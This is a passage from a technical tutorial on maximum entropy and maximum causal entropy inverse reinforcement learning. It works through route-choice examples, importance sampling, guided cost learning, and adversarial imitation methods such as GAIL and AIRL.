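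For the driver's ten trips, with two features and δ = 0.05, the formula gives β = 0.47. At zero weights, the model's counts differ from the driver's by 0.033 and 0.267. Both differences are within the allowance β, so the penalised weights are exactly zero. With the same averages, it would take 31 trips before any weight moved away from zero. The bound is very cautious because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for the worst possible distribution and the bound has to hold for all the features at once.

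Dudík and colleagues think a penalty based on each feature's observed variation is probably more useful in practice. In their experiments, they set β_k to a tuning constant times the standard error. With a constant of 1 and the usual small-sample correction, β is 0.15 for X and 0.16 for Y, and the fitted weights are (0, −0.44). On this evidence, the driver avoids Y somewhat, but we can't conclude anything about X. The unpenalised weight of −1.10 on X had a standard error of 1.15, so setting it to zero loses little.

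They also prove that if β comes from the formula above, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the penalised model's expected log loss on new trips exceeds that of any other weights θ* by at most 2β Σ_k |θ*_k|. For θ* = (−1.10, −1.79) and ten trips, this bound is 2.7, which is useless because assigning equal probabilities to the three routes already gives a loss of 1.10. With a thousand trips, the bound falls to 0.27.

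When only a few of many features matter, the guarantee for the l1 penalty worsens with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, while a comparable guarantee for a penalty on the Euclidean length of the weights worsens with the square root of the number of features. Dudík and colleagues caution that the Euclidean penalty may do better in practice than its guarantee suggests, so a practitioner with enough trips should hold some out and choose the penalty and strength that give those trips the highest log-likelihood.

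## Environments with chance transitions and maximum causal entropy

On the road map, every turn leads to a known place, so a driver who chooses the turns also chooses the route. In many other tasks, chance affects where an action leads. A robot's wheels slip, wind pushes a helicopter off course, and a driver cannot know in advance whether a road is blocked. The recorded path then depends on both the expert's choices and chance, but a reward should explain only the choices.

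Suppose a driver at S can take a main road, with reward 0, or a shortcut. Half the time the shortcut is clear and the reward is +2, and half the time it is blocked and the reward is −2. The driver learns which only after turning into it. Both roads have an expected reward of 0, so a driver who cares about expected reward has no reason to prefer either.

### The 2008 approximation

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues treated chance as if it were settled before the trip. An outcome sample o fixes the next state for every action, which makes the environment deterministic, so the path model applies. Averaging over the outcome samples gives

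P(ζ | θ) = Σ_o P(o) exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ, o),

where the sum includes only samples that make ζ possible. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, so this sum is usually out of reach. To simplify it, they assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every outcome sample. Z then moves outside the sum, and the probabilities of the remaining samples add up to the product of the transition probabilities along the path:

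P(ζ | θ) ≈ exp(θ · f(ζ)) Π_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) / Z(θ).

Both assumptions fail for the shortcut. When the shortcut is clear, Z = 1 + e² ≈ 8.39 and the driver takes it with probability 0.88. When it is blocked, Z = 1 + e⁻² ≈ 1.14 and the probability is 0.12. Averaging the two cases gives a probability of 0.5, which is reasonable, but the shortcut is clear on 88 per cent of the trips that use it, so the model describes a driver who can see the outcome before turning.

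The approximation makes this worse.

| Path | exp(reward) | Chance of the outcome | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.210 |
| Shortcut, clear | 7.389 | 1/2 | 3.695 | 0.776 |
| Shortcut, blocked | 0.135 | 1/2 | 0.068 | 0.014 |

The driver now takes the shortcut with probability 0.79 and finds it clear on 98 per cent of those trips. No real driver could do this, because even one who always took the shortcut would find it clear on only half of all trips. More generally, Gleave and Toyer note that no policy can give a path a probability above ε if the path contains a transition with probability ε.

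They describe the path model as letting the agent obtain better outcomes at a "log cost". In this example, raising the chance of a clear road from 50 to 98 per cent has a log cost of 0.60 units of reward, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new odds and the true ones. The shortcut's expected reward rises from 0 to 1.93, so the model values the shortcut at 1.33 after subtracting the log cost. If an indifferent driver took each road half the time, a learner using this model that knew the shortcut's rewards but not the main road's would infer that the main road was worth 1.33 instead of 0.

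The size of the error depends on the stakes.

| Reward if clear or blocked | Path model's probability of taking the shortcut | Path model's chance that it is clear once taken |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.501 | 0.55 |
| ±1 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| ±2 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ±5 | 0.99 | over 0.9999 |

When an action's possible outcomes differ little in reward, the model overestimates its value by about half the variance of that reward. The approximation is therefore harmless for a robot whose wheels sometimes slip by a centimetre, but not for one that might fall down the stairs.

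Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with an example simplified from a thesis by Ziebart (2010), *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. An agent can reach a goal with reward 1 by a long but certain path, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state with reward −100. Without discounting, the certain path has weight e and the shortcut has weight e/2, plus a negligible amount for the bad outcome. The path model therefore gives the shortcut a probability of one third, although its expected reward is −49.5. Lowering the bad outcome's reward to −1,000,000 would have practically no effect on this probability, because the outcome's weight is already close to zero. If the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough, the model even gives the shortcut a higher probability than the certain path.

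### A forward pass with different odds

The path model's expected number of visits to the clear shortcut is 0.776, but the algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 would compute 0.395. Its backward pass gives the driver a 0.79 probability of taking the shortcut, as the model does. Its forward pass then uses the true odds, which gives 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.395 expected visits each to the clear and the blocked shortcut.

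The difference affects the gradient. Suppose each outcome has its own weight and the expert takes the shortcut half the time, so that it averages 0.25 visits per trip to each outcome.

| Outcome | Expert's visits | Visits in the path model | True gradient | Visits in the 2008 forward pass | Gradient from that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.25 | 0.776 | −0.526 | 0.395 | −0.145 |
| Blocked | 0.25 | 0.014 | +0.236 | 0.395 | −0.145 |

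In the blocked-road example, even the sign of the gradient is wrong. With chance transitions, the published algorithm no longer performs gradient ascent on the likelihood of the model it is supposed to fit, as a finite-difference check would reveal. The exact messages of Snoswell and colleagues avoid this problem by computing visits under the path model itself.

With this mixture, if the 2008 loop reaches a zero difference, a policy that an agent can carry out matches the expert's feature counts, so the guarantee of equal return holds. The exact path model lacks this guarantee because it can match the counts by giving lucky outcomes more probability than the environment does. But the loop's weights still come from a backward pass that overvalues gambles.

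### What causal entropy leaves out

The entropy of a path that follows a policy has two sources besides the starting state. By the chain rule for entropy,

H(path) = H(S_0) + Σ_t H(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t) + Σ_t H(A_t | S_t).

The middle term is the transition entropy, which measures the randomness of the environment. The last term is the causal entropy, which measures the randomness of the agent's choices given what the agent knows when it makes them. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximising only the causal entropy.

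If the driver takes the shortcut with probability p, the path entropy is p log 2 plus the entropy of the choice itself. This sum is greatest at p = 2/3, whereas causal entropy, which counts only the entropy of the choice, is greatest at p = 1/2. A learner that maximised path entropy over policies would therefore send the driver into the shortcut more than half the time, only because its outcome is uncertain. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls the extra term "bonus entropy" and warns that it draws policies towards unpredictable parts of the environment.

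The 2008 approximation has a different fault. It favors gambles because it averages the exponentials of rewards instead of the rewards themselves. When all rewards are zero, its transition probabilities cancel the bonus, and the shortcut has probability 1/2.

A standard alternative in statistics is the conditional entropy of the actions given all the states, including later ones. For the shortcut this is zero, because where the driver ends up reveals which turn they took, but the driver did not know this at the junction. Causal entropy is never smaller than conditional entropy, since knowing later states can only reduce uncertainty about an earlier action.

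### Deriving the soft policy

The causal problem is to choose a policy that maximises

Σ_t H(A_t | S_t), subject to μ(π) = μ_E,

with the transition probabilities held fixed. As before, the constraint gets a list of multipliers θ, which act as reward weights. For a given θ, the policy must then maximise its expected reward plus its causal entropy.

This can be solved backwards from the end of the path. Suppose we already know the value V(s′) of every possible next state, and define

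Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

At s, the action probabilities should maximise

Σ_a π(a | s) (Q(s, a) − log π(a | s)),

subject to adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier η for the sum, gives Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) − 1 + η = 0. Each probability is therefore proportional to exp(Q(s, a)):

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)).

Substituting this back gives a maximum of log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)). Adding the reward of the state completes the recursion:

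V(s) = R(s) + log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)).

This is soft value iteration for environments with chance transitions, and it produces the soft policy. The backward pass of the 2008 path model averages exp(V(s′)) over the possible outcomes, while the causal version averages V(s′). For the shortcut, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2, the path model gives log(½e² + ½e⁻²) = 1.33 and the causal version gives 0. The logarithm of an average exponential is never below the plain average, so the path model can overvalue an uncertain action but never undervalue it. The soft policy takes each road with probability 0.5, however large the possible gain and loss. In the thesis example, it takes the dangerous shortcut with a probability of about 10⁻²².

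When every action has one certain outcome, both averages reduce to V(s′) and the two recursions are identical. Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal model then gives each path the same probability as the path model does, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes the same equivalence. The weights and route probabilities for the original road map therefore need no correction.

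A program needs only a small change:

```
Start with V(s) = R(s) for every state
repeat for each remaining step, keeping V(G) = R(G):
  for every state s except G and every action a:
    Q(s,a) = sum over s' of P(s'|s,a) * V(s')
  for every state s except G:
    V(s) = R(s) + log(sum over a of exp(Q(s,a)))
    pi(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) + R(s) - V(s))
```

In the deterministic case, the program can require arrival by a deadline by starting with Z = 0, and so V = −∞, everywhere except the goal. With chance transitions, a single possible outcome with V = −∞ makes the average −∞ too. If a robot's wheels slip on one step in ten, for example, no action guarantees arrival by any deadline, so every Q becomes −∞. The program must therefore use finite starting values, with a penalty for late arrival if lateness matters.

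The forward pass stays the same, but its expected visit counts are now exact because it uses the same transition probabilities as the soft policy. This holds only if the program stores a separate policy for each number of steps left. For the shortcut, the forward pass gives 0.25 expected visits to each outcome.

### The gradient and the convex dual

For trips that start at S, the dual function is now

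g(θ) = V(S) − θ · μ_E.

Differentiating the recursion for V gives

∇V(s) = f(s) + Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) ∇V(s′).

Each state contributes its own features plus the average gradient of the states that follow. Following the recursion to the end of the path gives ∇V(S) = μ(π), the expected feature counts of the soft policy. The learner minimises g, so it moves θ in the direction

−∇g(θ) = μ_E − μ(π),

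the same difference of feature counts as before. The outer loop, the penalties and the stopping rules all carry over. With a starting distribution, the average of V over the starting states replaces V(S).

The recursion shows that the dual is convex. V is linear in θ at the end of a path. Averaging convex functions over outcomes and taking the logarithm of a sum of their exponentials both preserve convexity, so V stays convex at every step back to S.

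Published descriptions disagree about whether the original (primal) problem is also convex. Gleave and Toyer write that in general it is not, whereas Ziebart and colleagues treat it as convex. The difference comes from the choice of variables. The feature constraints are nonlinear in the individual action probabilities because the probability of reaching a later state involves a product of earlier action probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the product of the action probabilities along each possible history as the variable, which makes the constraints linear.

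Ziebart and colleagues also extended the worst-case argument for maximum entropy. A forecaster predicts each action in turn, using only the states revealed so far, and an opponent chooses any policy with the known feature counts. Predicting with the soft policy that matches those counts gives the lowest worst-case log loss. For example, suppose the forecaster knows only that the driver's average reward is zero. Every policy satisfies this, because both roads are worth zero on average. Giving the shortcut a probability of 0.5 limits the loss to 0.69, but giving it the path model's 0.79 leads to a loss of 1.56 if the driver always takes the main road. Ziebart and colleagues state that maximising other entropies and then averaging over the unseen future does not guarantee the lowest worst-case loss.

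They tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. For demonstrations, they recorded five flights of 100 time steps each, using a hovering controller with noise added to its actions. Maximum margin planning learned a cost function from these imperfect flights, but the optimal controller for that function did badly under the true cost. The causal model's controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. They argue that, when costs are quadratic, this follows from matching the expert's quadratic features. The comparison did not include the 2008 path model, so it supports feature matching over maximum margin planning but doesn't test whether causal entropy helps.

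A later journal article by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describes the principle more generally, as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In inverse reinforcement learning, the expert's policy is the unknown process and the environment is the known one. The article also uses the principle to compute equilibrium strategies in sequential games.

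### Luck in a small set of demonstrations

The difference in feature counts is exactly the gradient of the log-likelihood of the recorded trips when transitions are deterministic, but the two are equal only on average when transitions involve chance.

Suppose a driver makes ten trips and takes the shortcut on five of them. By luck, it is clear on four of the five. The driver's average counts per trip are 0.4 for clear and 0.1 for blocked. The two outcomes have separate weights, w and l, both starting at zero. The soft policy takes the shortcut half the time and visits each outcome 0.25 times per trip, so the difference in feature counts is (+0.15, −0.15).

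One update with a step size of 1 changes the weights to (0.15, −0.15). The shortcut's average reward is still zero, so the policy does not change. Every later update is therefore the same, and the weights move apart without limit. No policy can match the counts (0.4, 0.1), because a policy cannot make the shortcut clear more often than it is blocked.

The likelihood of the driver's actions depends only on how often the driver took the shortcut. Five times in ten is exactly what the soft policy predicts at zero weights, so the likelihood gradient is zero. For one trip, the relation between the two objectives is

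Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) = θ · f(ζ) − V(S) − luck,

where luck = Σ_t (V(s_{t+1}) − Σ_s′ P(s′ | s_t, a_t) V(s′)).

The luck term compares the value of each state the expert reached with the average value of the states the same action could have led to. Its mean is zero whatever the expert does, as long as the MDP's transition probabilities are correct. Averaged over the ten trips, it is 0.3w when l = −w, and it drives the weights apart. Gleave and Toyer drop the term, assuming that the data follow the true transition probabilities. They note that a finite sample might not, but consider the approximation reasonable for large sets of demonstrations.

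The learner can remove the luck by keeping the expert's choices and replacing the observed outcomes with their known probabilities. The ten trips then have counts of (0.25, 0.25), and the drift disappears. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues stated their gradient for this case, where the expert's counts come from running the expert's complete policy in the known environment. In practice the learner must estimate that policy, which is hard for states the expert rarely visited. A footnote to the 2008 paper outlines a related procedure that fits the model to the recorded counts, then improves those counts by running the fitted policy in the MDP.

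A learner can also maximise the likelihood of the actions directly. But this likelihood is not always concave, because it includes the values of states that the expert might have reached but did not, and these values are convex in θ. An l1 penalty is simpler. In this example, any allowance β above 0.15 keeps both weights at zero.

On these trips, the exact path model's weights settle at 0.47 for clear and −0.92 for blocked instead of drifting, so the driver's good luck appears as a preference for clear roads. A driver who had met four blocked roads and one clear road would seem to prefer blocked ones.

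### Tasks without a fixed end

If the task goes on indefinitely and has a discount factor γ below 1, one policy suffices for all times. The recursion becomes

Q(s, a) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

with V computed from Q as before. If no value changes by more than δ, neither an average nor the logarithm of a sum of exponentials changes by more than δ, and multiplying by γ reduces this to γδ. Repeated sweeps therefore converge to a single solution. With γ = 0.9, a hundred sweeps shrink the initial error to less than 0.003 per cent of its size.

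Gleave and Toyer show that discounting also changes the corresponding likelihood, by raising the probability of the action at time t to the power γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, an action twenty steps into a demonstration counts 12 per cent as much as the first action. These weighted probabilities do not sum to 1 over all paths, so the discounted objective is not the likelihood of any distribution over paths.

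A demonstration that ends at a goal can count as an infinite path that stays in an absorbing state. Gleave and Toyer warn that many implementations silently give this state a reward of zero. If the learned reward can only be positive elsewhere, the agent always gains by delaying the end, whatever the demonstrations contain. They recommend learning the absorbing state's reward, or using tasks of fixed length when comparing algorithms. The entropy bonus causes a similar problem, so the absorbing state should have only one action. If it has four actions that all lead back to it and γ = 0.9, its soft value is log 4 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 13.9 even though its reward is zero.

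Discounting is a poor fit for a task like cruising for passengers, where tomorrow's fares matter as much as today's. The alternative is to match long-run averages per time step. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, likewise define the causal entropy as the long-run average of −log π(a_t | s_t). Their setting is a mean-field game, in which each member of a very large population responds to the distribution of all the others. They credit Wu and colleagues (2023) with the version for a single agent with a linear reward.

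Long-run averages require ergodicity, meaning that under every policy the agent's visits settle into one distribution that does not depend on where it started. This rules out trips that end at one of several destinations. Removing the discount factor also removes the argument for convergence, and the values no longer have a unique solution because adding a constant to all of them gives another solution. Alkır and colleagues fix both problems by subtracting from the transition probabilities a part that all states and actions share. If the shared part has probability 0.1, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.9, which has the same effect on convergence as a discount factor of 0.9.

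In two numerical examples, one about the spread of malware and one about consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the expert's. The theory assumes the expert's long-run statistics are known, so it does not account for the sampling error that caused the drift in the ten trips.

### The same equations in econometrics

Economists were using the soft recursion two decades before it appeared in inverse reinforcement learning. They used it in dynamic discrete choice, a field that also infers preferences from recorded decisions in an MDP. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the recursion to work by Rust in 1987 and 1988, which extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices.

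In these models the agent does not randomise. Before each choice it observes a private shock ε(a) for every action, such as a driver's mood or a phone call about roadworks, and takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The observer sees the state but not the shocks, so the choices look random. The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow a type 1 extreme value distribution with mean zero and scale σ. Two standard results then follow:

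P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

E[max_a (Q(s, a) + ε(a))] = σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

With σ = 1, these are the soft policy and the logarithm in soft value iteration. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether an agent prefers randomness or reacts to private shocks.

Whether the entropy term represents a real benefit to the driver depends on how the randomness is interpreted. If the main road and the shortcut both have Q = 0, the soft value at S is log 2 ≈ 0.69. In the econometric model this is a real benefit, because the driver takes whichever road happens to suit that day, and closing one of the roads would make the driver worse off by 0.69. If the randomness consists of mistakes, closing a road leaves the driver no worse off. Anyone who uses a recovered reward to judge whether a change would help people has to choose between these interpretations, and the recorded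 trips are not enough to determine which is right.

Rawat and Rust prefer the private shocks because they see no clear reason for a person to care about a policy's entropy. They mention work by Matejka and McKay (2015) that instead treats entropy as the cost of gathering information before a choice. That model leads to the same formula, but it covers a single decision, and extending it to sequences would require tracking what the agent has learned.

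The assumption of independent shocks also explains the trouble with duplicated roads. When a map-maker splits one road into two parallel lanes, each lane gets its own shock, and the better of two independent shocks is higher on average than a single shock. A driver's reasons for liking or avoiding one lane mostly apply to the other, so the two lanes' shocks should be almost the same. The soft policy cannot represent this unless the modeller merges the lanes.

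The two fields use the recovered preferences differently. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues (2022) that estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then simulated other tax rates. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past behaviour shows little about how people would respond to a lower tax. In the simulations, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol made most citizens better off, increased revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

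### A defence of the path model

Snoswell and colleagues argue that the path model deserves a better justification than the heuristic one of 2008, and they provide it. Let q(ζ) be the starting probability times the transition probabilities along a path, without any probabilities for the actions. They choose the distribution p over paths that minimises the KL divergence

Σ_ζ p(ζ) log (p(ζ) / q(ζ)),

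subject to feature matching and to probabilities that add up to 1. The calculation is the same as for maximum entropy except for the additional term log q(ζ), and the solution is

p(ζ) = q(ζ) exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ).

This is the 2008 formula, but here it is the exact solution to a well-defined problem and requires neither of the two assumptions about chance. Among the distributions that match the expert's counts, it is the closest to the environment's own dynamics.

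Their derivation also shows exactly how the two models differ. If p comes from a policy, the transition probabilities in p and q cancel, so p(ζ)/q(ζ) is the product of the action probabilities and the divergence is minus the causal entropy. Both models therefore optimise the same quantity, but the causal model is restricted to distributions that some policy can produce, while the path model can also change the transition probabilities, which adds to the divergence.

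Snoswell and colleagues suggest reading p as a time-varying policy, which is more flexible than a fixed one. This reading fails when transitions involve chance, because no policy can make the shortcut clear on 98 per cent of attempts. The path model could still describe an expert who knows more than the MDP contains, such as a driver with live traffic reports who takes shortcuts that are clear most of the time, but adding the traffic reports to the state would be better.

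The path model can resolve the ambiguity of the reward incorrectly, although they also count resolving it as an advantage. Suppose an expert follows the soft policy with true rewards of +2 for a clear road and −2 for a blocked one. Over many trips, the average count per trip approaches 0.25 for each outcome. The path model fits these counts best with both rewards at zero, at an average log-likelihood of −1.04 per trip, compared with −1.91 at the true rewards. More data only strengthens the false inference that the driver does not mind a blocked road, because any difference between the two rewards would shift the model's odds away from the even odds in the data. The causal model gives (0, 0) and (2, −2) the same likelihood, since only the sum of the two rewards affects a driver who cannot see which outcome is coming.

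## Large environments and unknown dynamics

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. To compute the model's counts, the two passes visit every state and use known transition probabilities, and they must be repeated whenever the reward changes. This takes little computation on a map with four places, but a national road network has too many states, even though the result of each turn is certain. For a robot that handles dishes, nobody can write down the transition probabilities, because they depend on friction and the exact moment of contact. The robot has to find good behaviour by trial and error, and the basic method repeats that search for every new reward.

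Continuous variables quickly produce too many states. Rawat and Rust point out that a grid with N points for each of d variables has Nᵈ states. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so even ten points per variable give 10¹⁴ states. They also cite a proof that, for any algorithm, the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables. Problems of this size need either an approximation or special structure, such as a road network where each segment leads to only a few others.

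### Neural-network rewards

A large environment also makes the reward harder to specify. With one free reward per state, a few demonstrations leave most rewards undetermined, and with a linear reward, someone has to choose the right features in advance. Wulfmeier and colleagues use a neural network that takes a state's features and returns its reward, and they train it on the difference between the expert's visits and the model's visits at each state. Backpropagation applies the chain rule through the network's layers to convert these differences into an update for each parameter. A network with a single linear layer and no constant term reproduces the original update.

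Their networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filter at every cell of a grid. A filter wider than one cell lets a cell's reward depend on the cells around it, so the designer doesn't have to compute features such as the distance to the nearest wall. But the network changes only how rewards depend on parameters, so the algorithm still runs both passes over every state. The forward pass in the published pseudocode mixes up the previous and the next state, much as the 2008 version did, and needs to be corrected before use.

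With a nonlinear reward, the log-likelihood is no longer concave, so two training runs can end with different rewards, and the guarantees of matched counts and equal return no longer hold. A more flexible reward can also predict worse when there are few demonstrations. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares reward models trained on 18 paths of museum visitors. A reward with 15 parameters predicted the visitors' positions better than a network with 1,601. The comparison used only four test paths, so it is weak evidence about networks in general.

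### Estimating the model's counts from sampled paths

A learner that can act in the environment, or in a simulator of it, can estimate the model's feature counts from paths it has tried. Those paths come from some sampling policy that differs from the model, so each path needs a weight that corrects for the difference. This technique is called importance sampling. Let q(ζ) be the probability of path ζ under the sampling policy. For M sampled paths,

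Z = Σ_ζ q(ζ) exp(R(ζ)) / q(ζ) ≈ (1/M) Σ_j w_j, where w_j = exp(R(ζ_j)) / q(ζ_j),

and the gradient becomes

∇L(θ) ≈ μ_E − Σ_j w_j f(ζ_j) / Σ_j w_j.

If transitions are stochastic, the path model's numerator and q(ζ) both contain the same product of transition probabilities. This product cancels in their ratio, leaving exp(R(ζ_j)) divided by the product of the action probabilities. Learning therefore does not require the transition probabilities.

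Estimates of Z are noisy when the importance weights vary widely. With the fitted reward weights of the road map, exp(R) is 1/3 for S-X-G, 1/6 for S-Y-G and 1/18 for S-Y-X-G. If a sampler picks each route equally often, their importance weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/6, whose mean is the correct Z of 5/9. The sampler needs 38 paths for a standard error of 10 per cent of Z. On longer paths, the importance weights of the successive sections multiply, so their relative variance grows. For a trip across fifty copies of this map in a row, the same accuracy would take about a billion paths.

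A sampler that rarely samples a good route does even worse. Suppose it takes S-X-G on 1 per cent of trips and divides the rest evenly between the other two routes. About 90 per cent of ten-path batches will not contain S-X-G. For those batches, the estimated gradient is about (0.45, −0.60), although the true gradient is zero.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel address this problem in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016). They describe relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (Boularias and colleagues, 2011) as an earlier sample-based method that uses a uniform sampling distribution. They instead adapt the sampling distribution as the reward changes. The weights are all equal, and the variance is zero, when q(ζ) is proportional to exp(R(ζ)), which is the distribution the model assigns to paths. So they collect a few paths, update the reward using all the paths collected so far, improve the sampling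 policy by a limited amount under the new reward without fully solving for it, and repeat.

The method needs two safeguards. The first is that each small batch of samples must also include some demonstrations. If a batch from the road map contains only routes through Y, each reduction of θ_Y by 1 raises the estimated log-likelihood by 0.6, without limit, because the estimate of Z has no term for S-X-G. Finn and colleagues report that their objective often became unbounded in this way until they added demonstrations to the batch.

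Second, the program must keep dividing by q(ζ), a step that some earlier work had suggested leaving out. Once the sampler follows the model, it already draws high-reward paths more often, so multiplying by exp(R) without the division counts the reward twice. On the road map, training without the division would stop at half the correct reward weights, and the policy would take S-X-G on 47 per cent of trips instead of 60.

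Finn and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each task. In one task the robot placed a plate in a dish rack, and in the other it poured almonds into a cup that it had to locate by camera. They learned neural-network rewards with both methods.

| Task | Relative-entropy method | Guided cost learning, policy from training | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the learned reward |
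|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The adaptive sampler clearly helped, but the last column matters most for someone who wants the reward itself. On the pouring task, the policy trained alongside the reward usually succeeded, while a policy trained afterwards on the same kind of reward usually failed. Finn and colleagues conclude that the learned rewards explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward in such cases. They also needed penalties to keep the network's rewards smooth and to make them rise steadily along each demonstration. The second penalty builds in the assumption that the expert is always approaching a goal.

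*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on guided cost learning and estimates Z from samples of the control policy. It describes earlier deep methods' need for many long demonstrations and sampled paths as a weakness.

Cancelling the transition probabilities doesn't stop the path model from overstating how often chance outcomes are favourable. In the earlier example of a shortcut worth +2 or −2, a sampler that takes each road half the time takes a clear shortcut on a quarter of its trips. After weighting, those trips make up 78 per cent of the total weight, the same inflated share as in the exact path model. To fit the causal model, a learner should train the sampler until it follows the soft policy, then average its feature counts without weights.

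### Training a classifier instead

The same estimate of Z can come from a classifier. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces imitations of the data while a discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. For paths, the policy is the generator and the demonstrations are the real examples. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, use a discriminator with the sampling probability built in:

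C(ζ) = (exp(R(ζ)) / Z) / (exp(R(ζ)) / Z + q(ζ)).

The classifier's output C(ζ) is the estimated probability that a path ζ came from the expert, given equal numbers of expert and sampled paths. Its log-odds are R(ζ) − log Z − log q(ζ). The sampling density q(ζ) is known, so training the classifier fits the reward R(ζ), with −log Z as a constant term.

On the road map with a uniform sampler, the best classifier assigns probabilities of 0.64 to S-X-G, 0.47 to S-Y-G and 0.23 to S-Y-X-G. Adding log q to each route's log-odds gives −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, which are the logarithms of the driver's shares. Only the weights θ_X = −1.10 and θ_Y = −1.79 with the constant Z = 5/9 produce all three values, and the exact method gives the same weights and constant.

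If p_E(ζ) is the expert's share of each route, the classifier moves the weights in the direction

μ_E − Σ_ζ (p_E(ζ) + q(ζ)) C(ζ) f(ζ).

The second term estimates the model's counts by importance weighting the demonstrations and sampled paths together. Finn and colleagues prove that this matches the estimate in guided cost learning when the learner approximates the unknown probabilities of the demonstrations with the current model. The approximation affects the step size. At zero weights with a uniform sampler, C is 1/2 for every route and the direction is (0.017, −0.133), exactly half the true gradient. The direction and the gradient are equal once the model reproduces the expert's shares.

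A classifier of whole paths still contains the product of all the action probabilities, so long paths remain difficult. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), usually called GAIL, classifies single state-action pairs and leaves out the policy's probability. It solves

min_π max_C E_expert[log C(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − C(s, a))] − λH(π),

where H is the causal entropy and λ its weight. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times an agent takes action a in state s. The best classifier for a given policy is ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). It exceeds 1/2 exactly where ρ_E − ρ_π is positive, and that difference is the gradient for a separate reward on each state-action pair.

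Ho and Ermon had proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is equivalent to a single choice of policy. In the notation of *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), that policy minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E),

where ψ* measures the mismatch in visits and depends on the penalty placed on the reward. GAIL's penalty makes this mismatch the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. The equivalence requires swapping the order of the search over rewards and the search over policies, which *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) justifies for an unrestricted class of rewards. A neural network of limited size satisfies this only approximately.

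GAIL can skip the explicit reward because it needs only a policy. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the classifier outputs 1/2 for every pair, which gives no information about what the expert prefers. With λ above zero, the policy stops slightly short of an exact match. Suppose the turn at S is the only choice and the driver goes to X 60 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, the learned policy goes to X 58.4 per cent of the time, and the classifier outputs 0.507 for X and 0.490 for Y. In theory, −log(1 − C) divided by λ is a reward that explains the learned policy, but in practice a small error in the trained classifier would hide a difference this small.

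Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, puts the policy's probability back into a classifier of single steps:

C(s, a) = exp(h(s, a)) / (exp(h(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

When the policy and the expert visit states equally often, the best h is log π_E(a | s), so h still contains information after the policy has matched the expert. For an expert who follows the soft policy, h equals R(s) + Q(s, a) − V(s), which mixes the reward with the value of everything that follows. On the road map, h is −0.51 for the turn from S to X, −0.92 for the turn from S to Y, and zero for the road from X to G. None of these is the reward of a place, although the h values along a complete route add up to the route's total reward minus log Z. Recovering the reward from h requires further assumptions, such as a reward that depends only on the state.

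### Solving less at each update

Sampling makes unknown dynamics manageable, but each policy still has to be learned by trial and error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove that for some tasks with |A| actions and T steps, the usual loop needs a number of interactions proportional to |A|ᵀ before the gap between its return and the expert's falls to half of the best possible return. A learner that gets a reward only at the end of one particular path may have to try nearly all the others first. With three actions and twenty steps, |A|ᵀ is about 3.5 billion.

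Swamy and colleagues start many of the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations, since these already lie on good paths. One version learns the last decision first and works backwards. From a state one step before the end, the learner only has to try the available actions once or a few times. The number of interactions per iteration then grows as T³|A|² instead of |A|ᵀ, apart from factors for accuracy and the number of candidate policies and rewards.

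The reward update still compares the expert's counts with the policy's, but the policy no longer has to be the best one for the current reward. Suppose that in every round i it earns at least as much as the expert, up to ε:

θ_i · (μ_E − μ(π_i)) ≤ ε.

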